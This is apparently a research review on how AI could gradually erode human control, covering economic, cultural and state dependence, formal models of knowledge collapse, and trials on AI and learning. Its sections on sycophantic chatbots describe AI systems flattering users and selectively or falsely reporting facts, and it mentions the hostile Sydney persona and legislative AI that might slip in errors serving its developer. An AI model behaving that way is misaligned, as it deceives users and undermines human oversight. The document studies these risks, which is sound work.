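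In the economy, people can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and they have money to buy it because others pay for their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, households would have less to spend unless governments redistributed income, and businesses would have less reason to make what households want. This change could begin before AI was able to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, which would leave fewer people with those skills and make replacement more attractive.

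Culture depends on people because, until now, ideas could spread only through human minds, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such a belief in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent this behaviour, so Sydney is also an example of people correcting the problem.

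States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Police officers, for example, can refuse an order to fire on a crowd that an automated force might carry out. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and can give its citizens less attention.

Trying to repair one of these ties can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to replace lost wages. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people rely more on the state staying responsive when it has less reason to be.

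Some researchers distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment counts as an intermediate-scale impact because people would still have formal control while their effective control declined.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that people will lose influence as they become less needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies look after them, largely because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, although it was democratic before it found the oil and its citizens also pay high taxes. These examples suggest that strong institutions can protect people whom the economy does not need. But workers have a reason to support pensioners, since they expect to grow old themselves, and every existing state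 still needs most of its adults. Nobody has seen what happens when almost no one is needed, as Kulveit and colleagues themselves emphasise.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most detailed sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas historically people have organised against technologies, fought over them and changed how others used them.

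People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Predictions about AI could likewise set off political movements or conflict before the predicted systems exist. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity", as opposed to a technological one.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also discuss checks between the economy, culture and the state at some length. Jedlička is right that they do not estimate how strong resistance would be, but does not estimate it either, and uses historical comparisons mainly to illustrate what might happen. Resistance could also go badly, because a government that used AI surveillance to suppress opponents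 of AI would speed up the loss of control those opponents feared. The objection is therefore a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but not to think a good outcome much more likely.

### AI that gives people more control

In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, an Edmonton working group (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019) asked what it would take for AI to make people freer and more equal. The group started from the early history of markets, which many people once expected to level society. The economies of scale of the industrial revolution then concentrated capital, and antitrust law and trade unions later restored some of the balance. The group asked whether AI could level society as people had expected markets to.

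One proposal is to give each person an AI agent that finds information, negotiates purchases and wages, explains legal rights and helps with political decisions. Groups could also share an agent. Drivers, for example, might use one to bargain with several ride-sharing companies, instead of working under an algorithm that serves a single company. For this to work, an agent must serve its user even when that conflicts with its maker's interests. It must also distinguish the user's lasting interests from passing impulses, and push back gently while leaving the final decision to the user. It must refuse to help with serious crimes, so somebody has to set the limits of its loyalty to the user.

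The group's other idea is to have AI use robust decision-making, which means looking for an option that performs acceptably under many possible futures and many views of what matters. Most automated systems instead look for the option with the highest score on a single measure. Suppose one traffic plan scores 10 out of 10 for speed and 2 for quiet streets, while another scores 7 for both. A program that gave speed 90% of the weight would choose the first plan, by 9.2 to 7. If drivers and residents each needed a score of at least 6 on the value they cared about, only the second plan would be acceptable. The method allows for disagreement about values, but people would still have to settle what counts as acceptable.

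Lempert had earlier contrasted two futures in *Bezos World or Levelers* (2019). Humans have less agency in the first, named after Amazon's founder, than in the second, which shares its name with a seventeenth-century English movement for political equality. Lempert suggested that AI with different goals and functions from today's common algorithms could help bring about the second. Parson and colleagues add that even mass unemployment might be liberating in a levelers' world, if people's incomes no longer depended on having a job.

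Newer work tries to turn human agency into something an AI can calculate. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the range of goals that the person could reach, whatever they actually want. In the version they favour, individual power is

log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²),

where each C is the chance that the person would attain one possible goal, discounted for delay. Someone who could certainly attain either of two goals has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, so the formula favours reliable choices over a larger number of gambles. The formula for a whole population gives extra weight to people with little power. With its inequality setting at 1, two people with 3 bits each score 2 together, while a person with 5 bits and another with 1 bit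 score about 0.9.

This approach avoids guessing what people really value. But it counts the AI's help when calculating each chance, so people who can do nothing without the AI may still count as powerful. The formula would reflect their dependence only if the AI's model of the world predicted that the help might stop. The work is theoretical so far, and Heitzig and Potham leave testing to a companion paper.

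Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also the strongest reply to the case for personal agents. They hold that institutions can drift away from people's interests even when every AI system does exactly what its user asks. If everybody had a faithful negotiator, for example, people might still stop learning to negotiate, and whoever had the most computing power might still get the best deals. Parson and colleagues saw part of this problem. They worried that people would lose skills and a sense of duty if AI took over settling disputes, and they expected powerful companies to fight systems that threatened their profits. They described their proposals as speculative, the product of two days of discussion. The proposals show that AI could be arranged to strengthen human control, but they give little reason to expect companies to do this.

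### Lasting changes without human-level AI

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually outcompete people in almost every role. Less capable systems might also change society permanently through at least five routes: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, the distribution of power, knowledge, and values.

In science, AlphaFold 2 does little except predict the shapes of proteins, yet it solved much of a problem that had delayed biologists for years. A similarly specialised program might help eliminate a disease permanently, or help someone design a dangerous pathogen. In international relations, better translation and new ways to make binding commitments could help governments cooperate. But programs that located hidden nuclear launch sites could tempt a government to strike first, and automated border defences could start fighting without anyone ordering it.

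AI could change a society's power structure, knowledge and values without being able to do everything a person can. Power could shift if a few companies or governments owned the most productive systems and used their advantage to keep others out, although faster growth might also reduce poverty. AI tools could help societies solve problems, or lead to knowledge collapse if people stopped finding things out for themselves. A government could also use ordinary AI to monitor its citizens and teach them its ideology, making itself much harder to replace.

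Makrehchi gives a reason to doubt that such changes would escape control. Reviewing upheavals that include writing, the printing press, the Black Death and nuclear weapons, Makrehchi finds that institutions eventually absorbed each one. But institutions can absorb a change without reversing it. Governments survived the arrival of nuclear weapons, but every government since 1945 has had to live with them. These cases therefore support the claim that limited technologies can have permanent effects, but weaken the claim that people lose control as a result.

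People also predict social effects badly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and some harms of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while widely expected harms, such as AI manipulation of elections, had not materialised by 2025. It is much easier to believe that at least one of the five routes will matter than to say which one, or in which direction.

### A legislature that drafts its laws with AI

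A parliament could use one AI system both to draft its bills and to explain them to members. Members would keep full formal control, since they could still debate and vote, amend any clause, repeal any law and cancel the AI contract. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar future, in which politicians also ask AI which laws to pass and what existing law means, and people need more AI to check the results.

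The share of text written by AI would be weak evidence about whether members of parliament had effective control, because they already vote on bills they have not read and rely on officials, party colleagues and lobbyists. A low number of amendments would also be ambiguous, since members might have stopped paying attention or might be getting better drafts. Researchers would need to compare the parliament before and after it adopted AI, using tests that can distinguish inattention from better drafting.

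One test would be to put serious errors into mock bills and count the errors that members and their staff find without AI. For example, human drafters might once have made 10 serious errors in every 100 bills, and reviewers might have caught 80% of them, so 2 became law. An AI might make only 2 errors per 100 bills, but if reviewers were out of practice and caught only 30%, 1.4 would become law. Fewer errors would reach the statute book even though the parliament had become much worse at finding them. This would not matter much until the AI began to make more errors, or errors that served its developer, because few people would then be able to detect the change.

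Researchers could also randomly assign members different but equally accurate AI summaries of the same mock bill, for example one that leads with the cost and one that leads with the benefits. If members' votes depended on which summary they read, and they could not explain the bill's main effects in their own words, the system would be steering decisions that members formally made. Officials' briefings might have had the same influence before AI, so the test should also include summaries written by people.

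The parliament could then suspend the system for a month to test whether members and staff could still produce sound urgent legislation, even slowly. If they could not, they would have no practical way to exercise their right to cancel the contract. A large backlog in the first week would be weak evidence of this, since any organisation struggles when it loses a familiar tool. Failure after a reasonable period of retraining would be much stronger evidence.

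An election would provide a further check, because a new majority should be able to give the system different aims, get different laws and correct them if they work badly. Parson and colleagues imagined a version of this that would increase democratic control, in which citizens set goals for an administrative AI, watch the outcomes and adjust the goals. If new instructions changed the wording of bills but had little influence on their effects, and nobody in parliament could find out why, the new majority would have lost effective control even if it had won every vote since the election.

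For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular content people still create. These figures would measure how quickly AI was replacing human participation but not whether people could still overrule it, so tests like those in the parliament would also be needed.

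### What argument alone cannot settle

Most of these writers could accept that some forces weaken human control and others protect it. Companies want to save money by removing people from decisions, while voters, courts and professional bodies sometimes stop them. The outcome depends on how strong each force is and how soon it acts, which cannot be deduced from premises about incentives. A mathematical model can show which of these quantities matter most, but researchers still have to measure them.

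Researchers can already make some of the measurements, such as how well people who work with AI still catch its mistakes. States' dependence on their citizens is much harder to test, because no country has yet run without the labour of most of its people. Evidence will come from partial cases, such as oil states or occupations that AI has largely taken over, and researchers will have to judge how closely these resemble a society in which AI does most of the work.

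## Formal models of shared knowledge and belief

Researchers have built two main kinds of mathematical model of how AI could erode the knowledge and judgement that effective control depends on. In models of knowledge collapse, people rely on AI answers and stop producing or seeking shared knowledge. In models of belief spirals, a chatbot that agrees too readily makes its user confident of something false. Related models describe homogenisation, the loss of variety when many people use the same system. With mathematical models, researchers can easily change one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds.

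### A store of knowledge that leaks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society's public knowledge shrinks by 10% a year, as facts go out of date and experts retire, and gains 10 units a year from people who publish what they learn. It settles at 100 units, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. Then AI starts answering people's questions, and 60% of contributors stop publishing, so the gain drops to 4 units. Public knowledge falls to 94 units after one year and about 75 after five, and eventually settles at 40. But if AI itself adds 6 units of sound knowledge a year, the total gain is still 10 and public knowledge stays at 100.

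Only correct additions count towards the store, so if half of the AI's 6 units were wrong and people discarded those, the store would settle at 70. The illustration also leaves out how people respond as the store shrinks. Scarce knowledge might become more valuable and draw contributors back, or learning might become less rewarding and drive more of them away. The two main published models rest on opposite assumptions about this.

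### Cheap answers from the middle

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people who repeatedly choose between learning something the traditional way, learning it more cheaply from AI, and not learning it. Knowledge of a subject is represented as a bell-shaped curve, with common views in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Traditional learners draw samples from the whole curve. AI users draw only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, limits that would exclude about 45% of a normal curve. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge, and people earn more if their sample brings it closer to the truth. The model therefore assumes that people have a reason to return to traditional learning when rare knowledge becomes scarce.

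Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The gap was 0.09 when AI answers cost as much as traditional learning, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half the price. Peterson describes the last gap as 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09. The gap was smaller when people learned faster which source had recently been worthwhile.

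The narrowing gets steadily worse only because of how Peterson models generations. Every ten rounds, a new generation treats existing public knowledge as the full range and looks no further. Without this step, the public loses at most the tails that AI leaves out, and the loss then stops. Peterson also means "generation" to cover AI systems that summarise each other's summaries.

The result also depends on how much AI leaves out. The effect was minimal when AI omitted only views more than two standard deviations from the middle. Peterson asked four language models what human well-being depends on, and they mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and the Islamic philosopher al-Ghazali 62 times. But when the prompt asked for thinkers from a named region, an index of how evenly the answers were spread, where 1 is perfectly even, rose from 0.55 to 0.86. Users can therefore recover some rarer views if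 they know to ask for them.

### Advice that replaces learning

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assumed that people put less effort into learning when knowledge is scarce. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People learn both through the same effort. Each person adds too little to general knowledge to benefit noticeably from their own contribution, so people make the effort to help with their own case. If an AI agent gives them accurate advice on that case, they have less reason to learn, and they add less to the public's general knowledge.

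The stock of general knowledge in the next period is

X′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)),

where X is the current stock, e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much public knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. This is a version of the leaking store in which people choose e. They choose less effort when AI advice is more accurate. They also choose less when X is low, because in this model the details of a case are worthless to someone without general knowledge. A shrinking stock therefore discourages learning further.

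Whether the stock of knowledge shrinks to nothing depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical elasticity is 4, where a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. When little knowledge remains, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is above 4, people's actual effort falls by even more, so the stock keeps shrinking. Such a society can still keep a high stock if it starts with enough knowledge and AI is only moderately accurate, but beyond a certain level of AI accuracy, its knowledge always collapses.

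Below an elasticity of 4 there is no such trap, but more accurate advice still lowers the stock of public knowledge. As accuracy rises, people become better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the central result depends on an elasticity that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. This is a fair criticism of the prediction of total collapse, but the gradual decline doesn't require a high elasticity, only that people produce public knowledge mainly as a by-product of solving their own problems. That assumption fits a programmer who posts a fix online better than a scientist whose job is to publish. In an extension of the model where a 1% rise in effort adds only 0.5% to the public contribution, the critical elasticity doubles to 8.

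Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next, and argues that overlapping generations would change the results on stability. This is plausible, because the trap depends on what happens when both knowledge and effort are close to zero. If some grandparents, teachers or enthusiasts kept learning and explaining regardless of the reward, effort would never get that low. Peterson's model depends on new generations inheriting a narrow view of the world, whereas Robbins expects older people to pass on a broader one. Both could be right about different kinds of knowledge.

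Checking copied information can also help. Rogers' paradox, from the study of cultural evolution, is that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers do well only while enough other people still find things out for themselves. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated people who could also learn from an AI that tracked the population's average. The paradox held, but disappeared when people could relearn something for themselves after copying failed. This remedy works only if people notice the failure, which is hard when an answer is merely incomplete.

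The model of Acemoglu and colleagues implies contentious policies. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of such AI. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with some exceptions. A cap would also withhold better advice from a patient today to benefit people in the future. Helping more people pool what they learn has no such drawback in the model, because it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

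### AI that adds to the store

The most serious objection to these models is that AI also produces and checks knowledge. In the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, AI cannot create general knowledge. Yet AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof-checking programs can confirm such results without relying on anyone's judgement.

Acemoglu and colleagues deal with this in an extension that adds a constant AI contribution to X + λIe in the equation, so zero knowledge is no longer a possible resting point. They describe the new lowest outcome as a low but positive level of knowledge, but the equation doesn't require it to be low. Suppose the world changes at a rate that limits the stock of knowledge to 100 units, and people make no effort. An AI contribution of 1 unit per period would hold the stock at about 10, 10 units would hold it at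 27, and 100 units would hold it at 62. Whether AI prevents a collapse therefore depends on how much sound knowledge it adds.

This will differ greatly between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues list games, the search for algorithms and formal proofs as areas where AI can produce something really new, because a program can check whether the result is correct. In fields where checking is slow or costly, they expect AI to recycle its own output. A computer cannot verify the best treatment for a rare illness or the reasons for a local shortage of teachers the way it verifies a proof. Somebody has to collect new observations, and if AI has discouraged the people who used to do so, the problem the model describes remains.

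In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, expect that AI agents may design experiments, test hypotheses and maintain archives on their own. They see large benefits if the agents are reliable, but also a risk that human review of AI's work becomes obsolete. A society could then accumulate true results but have less control in practice, because fewer people could judge those results. Neither Peterson nor Acemoglu and colleagues model this possibility, because both count knowledge without including how many people understand it.

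### Many users, one system

Variety can shrink even when every answer is good. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measured diversity as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random. If a share x of people use the same AI, diversity is

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B,

where H is the average difference between two pieces by people working alone, A is the difference between two pieces made with AI, and B is the difference between one of each.

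With invented values of H = 1, A = 0.6 and B = 0.9, diversity falls to 0.85 when half the population uses the AI and to 0.6 when everyone does. Later users therefore reduce diversity more than early ones. If B were 1.1, because the AI offered ideas that people rarely had, diversity would rise slightly to 1.02 at 20% use but still end at 0.6. A small trial could therefore find that an AI tool increases diversity even though universal use would reduce it.

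The formula is simple arithmetic, so the worrying result comes from the measured values. Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of eight creative tasks for each way of working with the AI. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested a cloud, energy-stealing aliens and an artist erasing an illusion, while the AI's examples were all variations on drifting dark matter. Raters generally gave AI-assisted work higher marks, but answers generally became less diverse as people used the AI more, and diversity fell most when people simply copied the AI's answer. Closer interaction with the AI and a mixture of AI models preserved more variety.

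The formula takes H as fixed, although people who work without AI still read what others write with it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers and an AI that adapt to one another. Depending on the set-up, the writers converge on one shared style or each settle into a separate style, and personalised AI can sometimes preserve their differences. Individuals have little reason to protect variety. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites evolutionary modelling by Zhong and colleagues in which AI use that benefits individuals can spread even though it reduces the variety that groups need.

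A shared AI can also distort what people learn from one another. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and then influences them through its answers. If the AI updates too quickly, no range of ways of weighting people's beliefs reliably improves learning. Systems trained on local or specialised data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes it worse on at least one subject.

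Ghafouri (2025) is more optimistic about standardisation in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*. If AI puts the findings of different fields into a common form, a biologist may find it easier to use an idea from economics. Variety could then fall within each field but rise overall. Ghafouri says this depends on people questioning and recombining AI answers instead of just accepting them. A study of one creative task would miss such a gain because it could not measure ideas moving between fields.

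### An adviser that flatters

A belief spiral can arise between one user and one chatbot. In another invented example, a user who thinks a belief has a 50% chance of being true asks a chatbot about it three times, and it agrees every time. The user treats the replies as independent and considers each one four times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. Each reply therefore multiplies the odds by four, so three replies take them from 1:1 to 64:1, and the user becomes 98.5% sure. But if the chatbot just echoes the user, it would have agreed whether the belief was true or false. Its agreement carries no information, and the user should still be at 50%.

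A real chatbot may echo the user some of the time and answer independently the rest. Suppose it echoes the user half the time, and otherwise agrees with 80% of the user's true beliefs and 20% of the false ones. Overall, it agrees with 90% of true beliefs and 60% of false ones, so agreement is only 1.5 times as likely when a belief is true as when it is false. For a user who starts out 50% confident, three agreements would justify about 77% confidence.

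*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to long conversations. The user in its model is an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one. With probability π, the reply is sycophantic, and the chatbot says whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise the reply is impartial, and the chatbot picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully.

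Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. Each fact was weak evidence, so a user who started undecided needed 12 more facts on the false side than on the true side to become that sure. Users very rarely did so with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened to half the users. Without trying to persuade users of anything in particular, the chatbot reinforces whatever opinion they express, which makes them more likely to express it again.

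Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was to make the chatbot truthful, which reduced spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. To a user worried about vaccines, for example, it could report a child's severe allergic reaction and leave out a new study that found no link with autism. The basic result also depends on the user's mistaken assumption that the chatbot is impartial, so the second remedy was to warn users that it might flatter them. Spirals became much rarer, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels of π, users increasingly noticed the flattery and discounted it. Warned users were more vulnerable to a truthful flatterer than to one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

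Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a spiral. This limit holds only for people as isolated as the user in the model, who never asks a friend or looks anything up. Even an imperfect reasoner might escape a spiral by consulting one source that does not adjust its answers to the user's opinion. People who withdraw from others while talking to a chatbot are closer to the modelled user, and contact with somebody who disagrees may help them more than a warning.

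*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) derives a similar result mathematically. If an adviser chooses examples to fit each user's current guess, users on average get no closer to the truth, but each grows more confident in that guess. The paper's experiment with a default chatbot was consistent with this. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds the user's own bias and liking for flattery to a mathematical model. The model then has two stable states of belief, one of which is delusional.

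*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some evidence for the feedback itself, from logs of conversations in which users expressed delusions. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This supports the idea of a loop, but it cannot rule out other causes, such as a worsening illness, or show how common such spirals are among ordinary users.

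### What researchers would have to measure

| Quantity | Finding that would support the worrying models | Finding that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of learning effort | Effort falls more than 4% for each 1% fall in its reward | Effort falls much less than this |
| Response to scarce knowledge | People give up learning as public sources deteriorate | People return to original sources |
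| What newcomers look for | They search only among views that AI commonly mentions | They seek out what AI omits |
| Sound knowledge added by AI | AI adds less than people stop contributing | AI adds as much or more |
| Variety across a population | AI-assisted work becomes more alike as use spreads | Variety holds steady, or gains between fields make up for losses within them |
| Weight that users give to a chatbot's agreement | They treat it as independent evidence and check nowhere else | They discount it and consult other sources |

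Experiments with individuals could measure the elasticity of effort and the weight users give to agreement. The amount of sound knowledge that AI adds is much harder to measure, because there is no common unit for a theorem, a repair tip and a medical observation. Falling contributions to public question sites suggest that people are making less public effort, but they do not show whether AI has replaced the lost contributions. Researchers would probably have to compare what AI adds with what people no longer contribute, one field at a time. In software, for example, they could count how many new faults have a correct public explanation within a month, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

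## Experiments on human skill and performance

Models of knowledge collapse depend on whether people learn less when AI can answer for them. Researchers can study this by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and then testing them, but the result depends heavily on whether people still have the AI during the test. The test measures assisted performance if they do and unaided skill if they don't.

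Suppose a trainee auditor finds 6 out of 10 errors in a company's accounts alone and 9 with AI. A year later, the trainee still finds 9 with AI but only 5 alone. An employer who inspects only the finished work would see the trainee finding three more errors per audit than they first found alone, while a researcher who tests only unaided skill would see them finding one fewer. But a trainee who never had AI might have improved from 6 to 8 in that year, in which case AI use would have lowered the first trainee's unaided score by three. A trial therefore has to measure performance both with and without AI, and include a comparison group that does not use it.

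It is well established that AI can improve people's performance while they use it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) lists earlier research in which call-centre workers resolved 15% more issues with AI, consultants completed 12.2% more tasks and programmers finished a task 55.5% faster. The least experienced people usually gained most, although AI advice to small businesses in Kenya helped the strong performers and hurt the weak ones. Shen and Tamkin also cite Wiles and colleagues, who found that consultants who had used AI for data science lost their new abilities when they lost access to it, and who therefore compared AI to an exoskeleton.

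### A plain chatbot and a guarded one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest trials to measure both skill and performance. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then sat an exam without books or laptops.

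The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT's that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

Classes without AI averaged 28 points out of 100 during practice. Those using GPT Base scored 14 points higher (48%), and those using GPT Tutor scored 36 points higher (127%). All pupils then took an exam without AI. Classes that had practised without AI averaged 32, and pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower (17%). That is about 0.2 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far people's scores spread that makes different tests easier to compare. Pupils who had practised with GPT Tutor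 did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes were probably not the main cause of the lower exam scores. Although pupils did much worse in practice on problems where it tended to reason wrongly, their disadvantage on the matching exam problems was not detectably larger. Pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the chatbot as a crutch. GPT Tutor both withheld answers and made fewer mistakes, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of these two differences.

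The pupils did not notice the effect on their learning. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

### Tutors that raised learning

Other trials have found that AI improves unaided skill. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Half of the 194 students used the tutor at home for one topic while the rest attended class, and the groups swapped for the next topic. The median student's gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and most students took less time.

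Students in the class solved problems together and got feedback from the lecturer, so this was a demanding comparison. But the tutor was also very different from an ordinary chatbot. It used the same exercises as the class and the feedback that Kestin had planned to give there, and was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer, KQED reported. The result shows what experienced teachers can build for two lessons on subjects they know well, but not that students learn more from an ordinary chatbot than in class.

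*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti et al., 2025) reports on a World Bank trial in Nigeria that offered first-year senior secondary students six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a widely available tool that ran on GPT-4. Teachers supervised the sessions. On a pen-and-paper test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, students offered the sessions scored 0.31 SD higher than those who were not. The gain in English alone was 0.23 SD.

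De Simone and colleagues compared students in the programme with students who had no extra sessions, so their estimate includes the benefit of extra hours of English and a teacher's attention. A human tutor might have achieved as much in the same hours. The trial is still good evidence that a general chatbot can be part of an effective programme where teaching is scarce.

Students can also learn from complete solutions if they study them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* found, in a study of 274 people, that those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. The difference between the gains from ChatGPT's help and from help written by human tutors was not statistically significant. These results make it unlikely that seeing an answer is harmful in itself.

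### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied adults learning something for work. They recruited 52 people who used Python, a programming language, at least weekly, and gave each up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

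The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 SD. Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17%, though it is about 15% of the total score. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how to debug. People also need this skill to supervise AI, so losing it could make their control less effective.

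On average, the AI group did not finish significantly faster. Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the chatbot. But the average times may understate how much AI helped, because four people without AI ran out of time, while everyone with AI finished both tasks.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they had worked.

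| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
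| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who had AI write everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts, and scored 26 percentage points lower on the quiz. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted to understand the library may have both asked better questions and done better on the quiz. Because access to AI was randomly assigned, the experiment shows that access reduced learning in this setting, but it does not prove that asking for explanations prevented the loss.

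In an earlier attempt at the experiment, on another recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Without such monitoring, researchers running similar trials may be comparing two groups that both use AI.

### Ten minutes with GPT-5

The loss also occurred with a newer and more accurate model. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials, each lasting about 15 minutes, with 1,222 American adults in total. People in the AI groups could ask GPT-5, which already had the correct solutions, for help with a series of problems. The experimenters then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three final problems.

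In the first trial, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final fraction problems, compared with 74% for those who had practised without it, a gap of 0.45 SD. This estimate is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that threshold if they had AI. A second trial instead excluded people based on a test they took before the AI was available. The scores were 71% and 77%, a gap of 0.20 SD. In a third trial, which used reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%, a gap of 0.42 SD.

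Ten minutes is too short for the AI users to have forgotten how to add fractions, but they may have had less useful practice or been less willing to work hard once the help had gone. They skipped more of the final problems, although in the second trial this difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even if they could have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each trial. Participants also had little reason to persist, because they got the same pay whatever their score.

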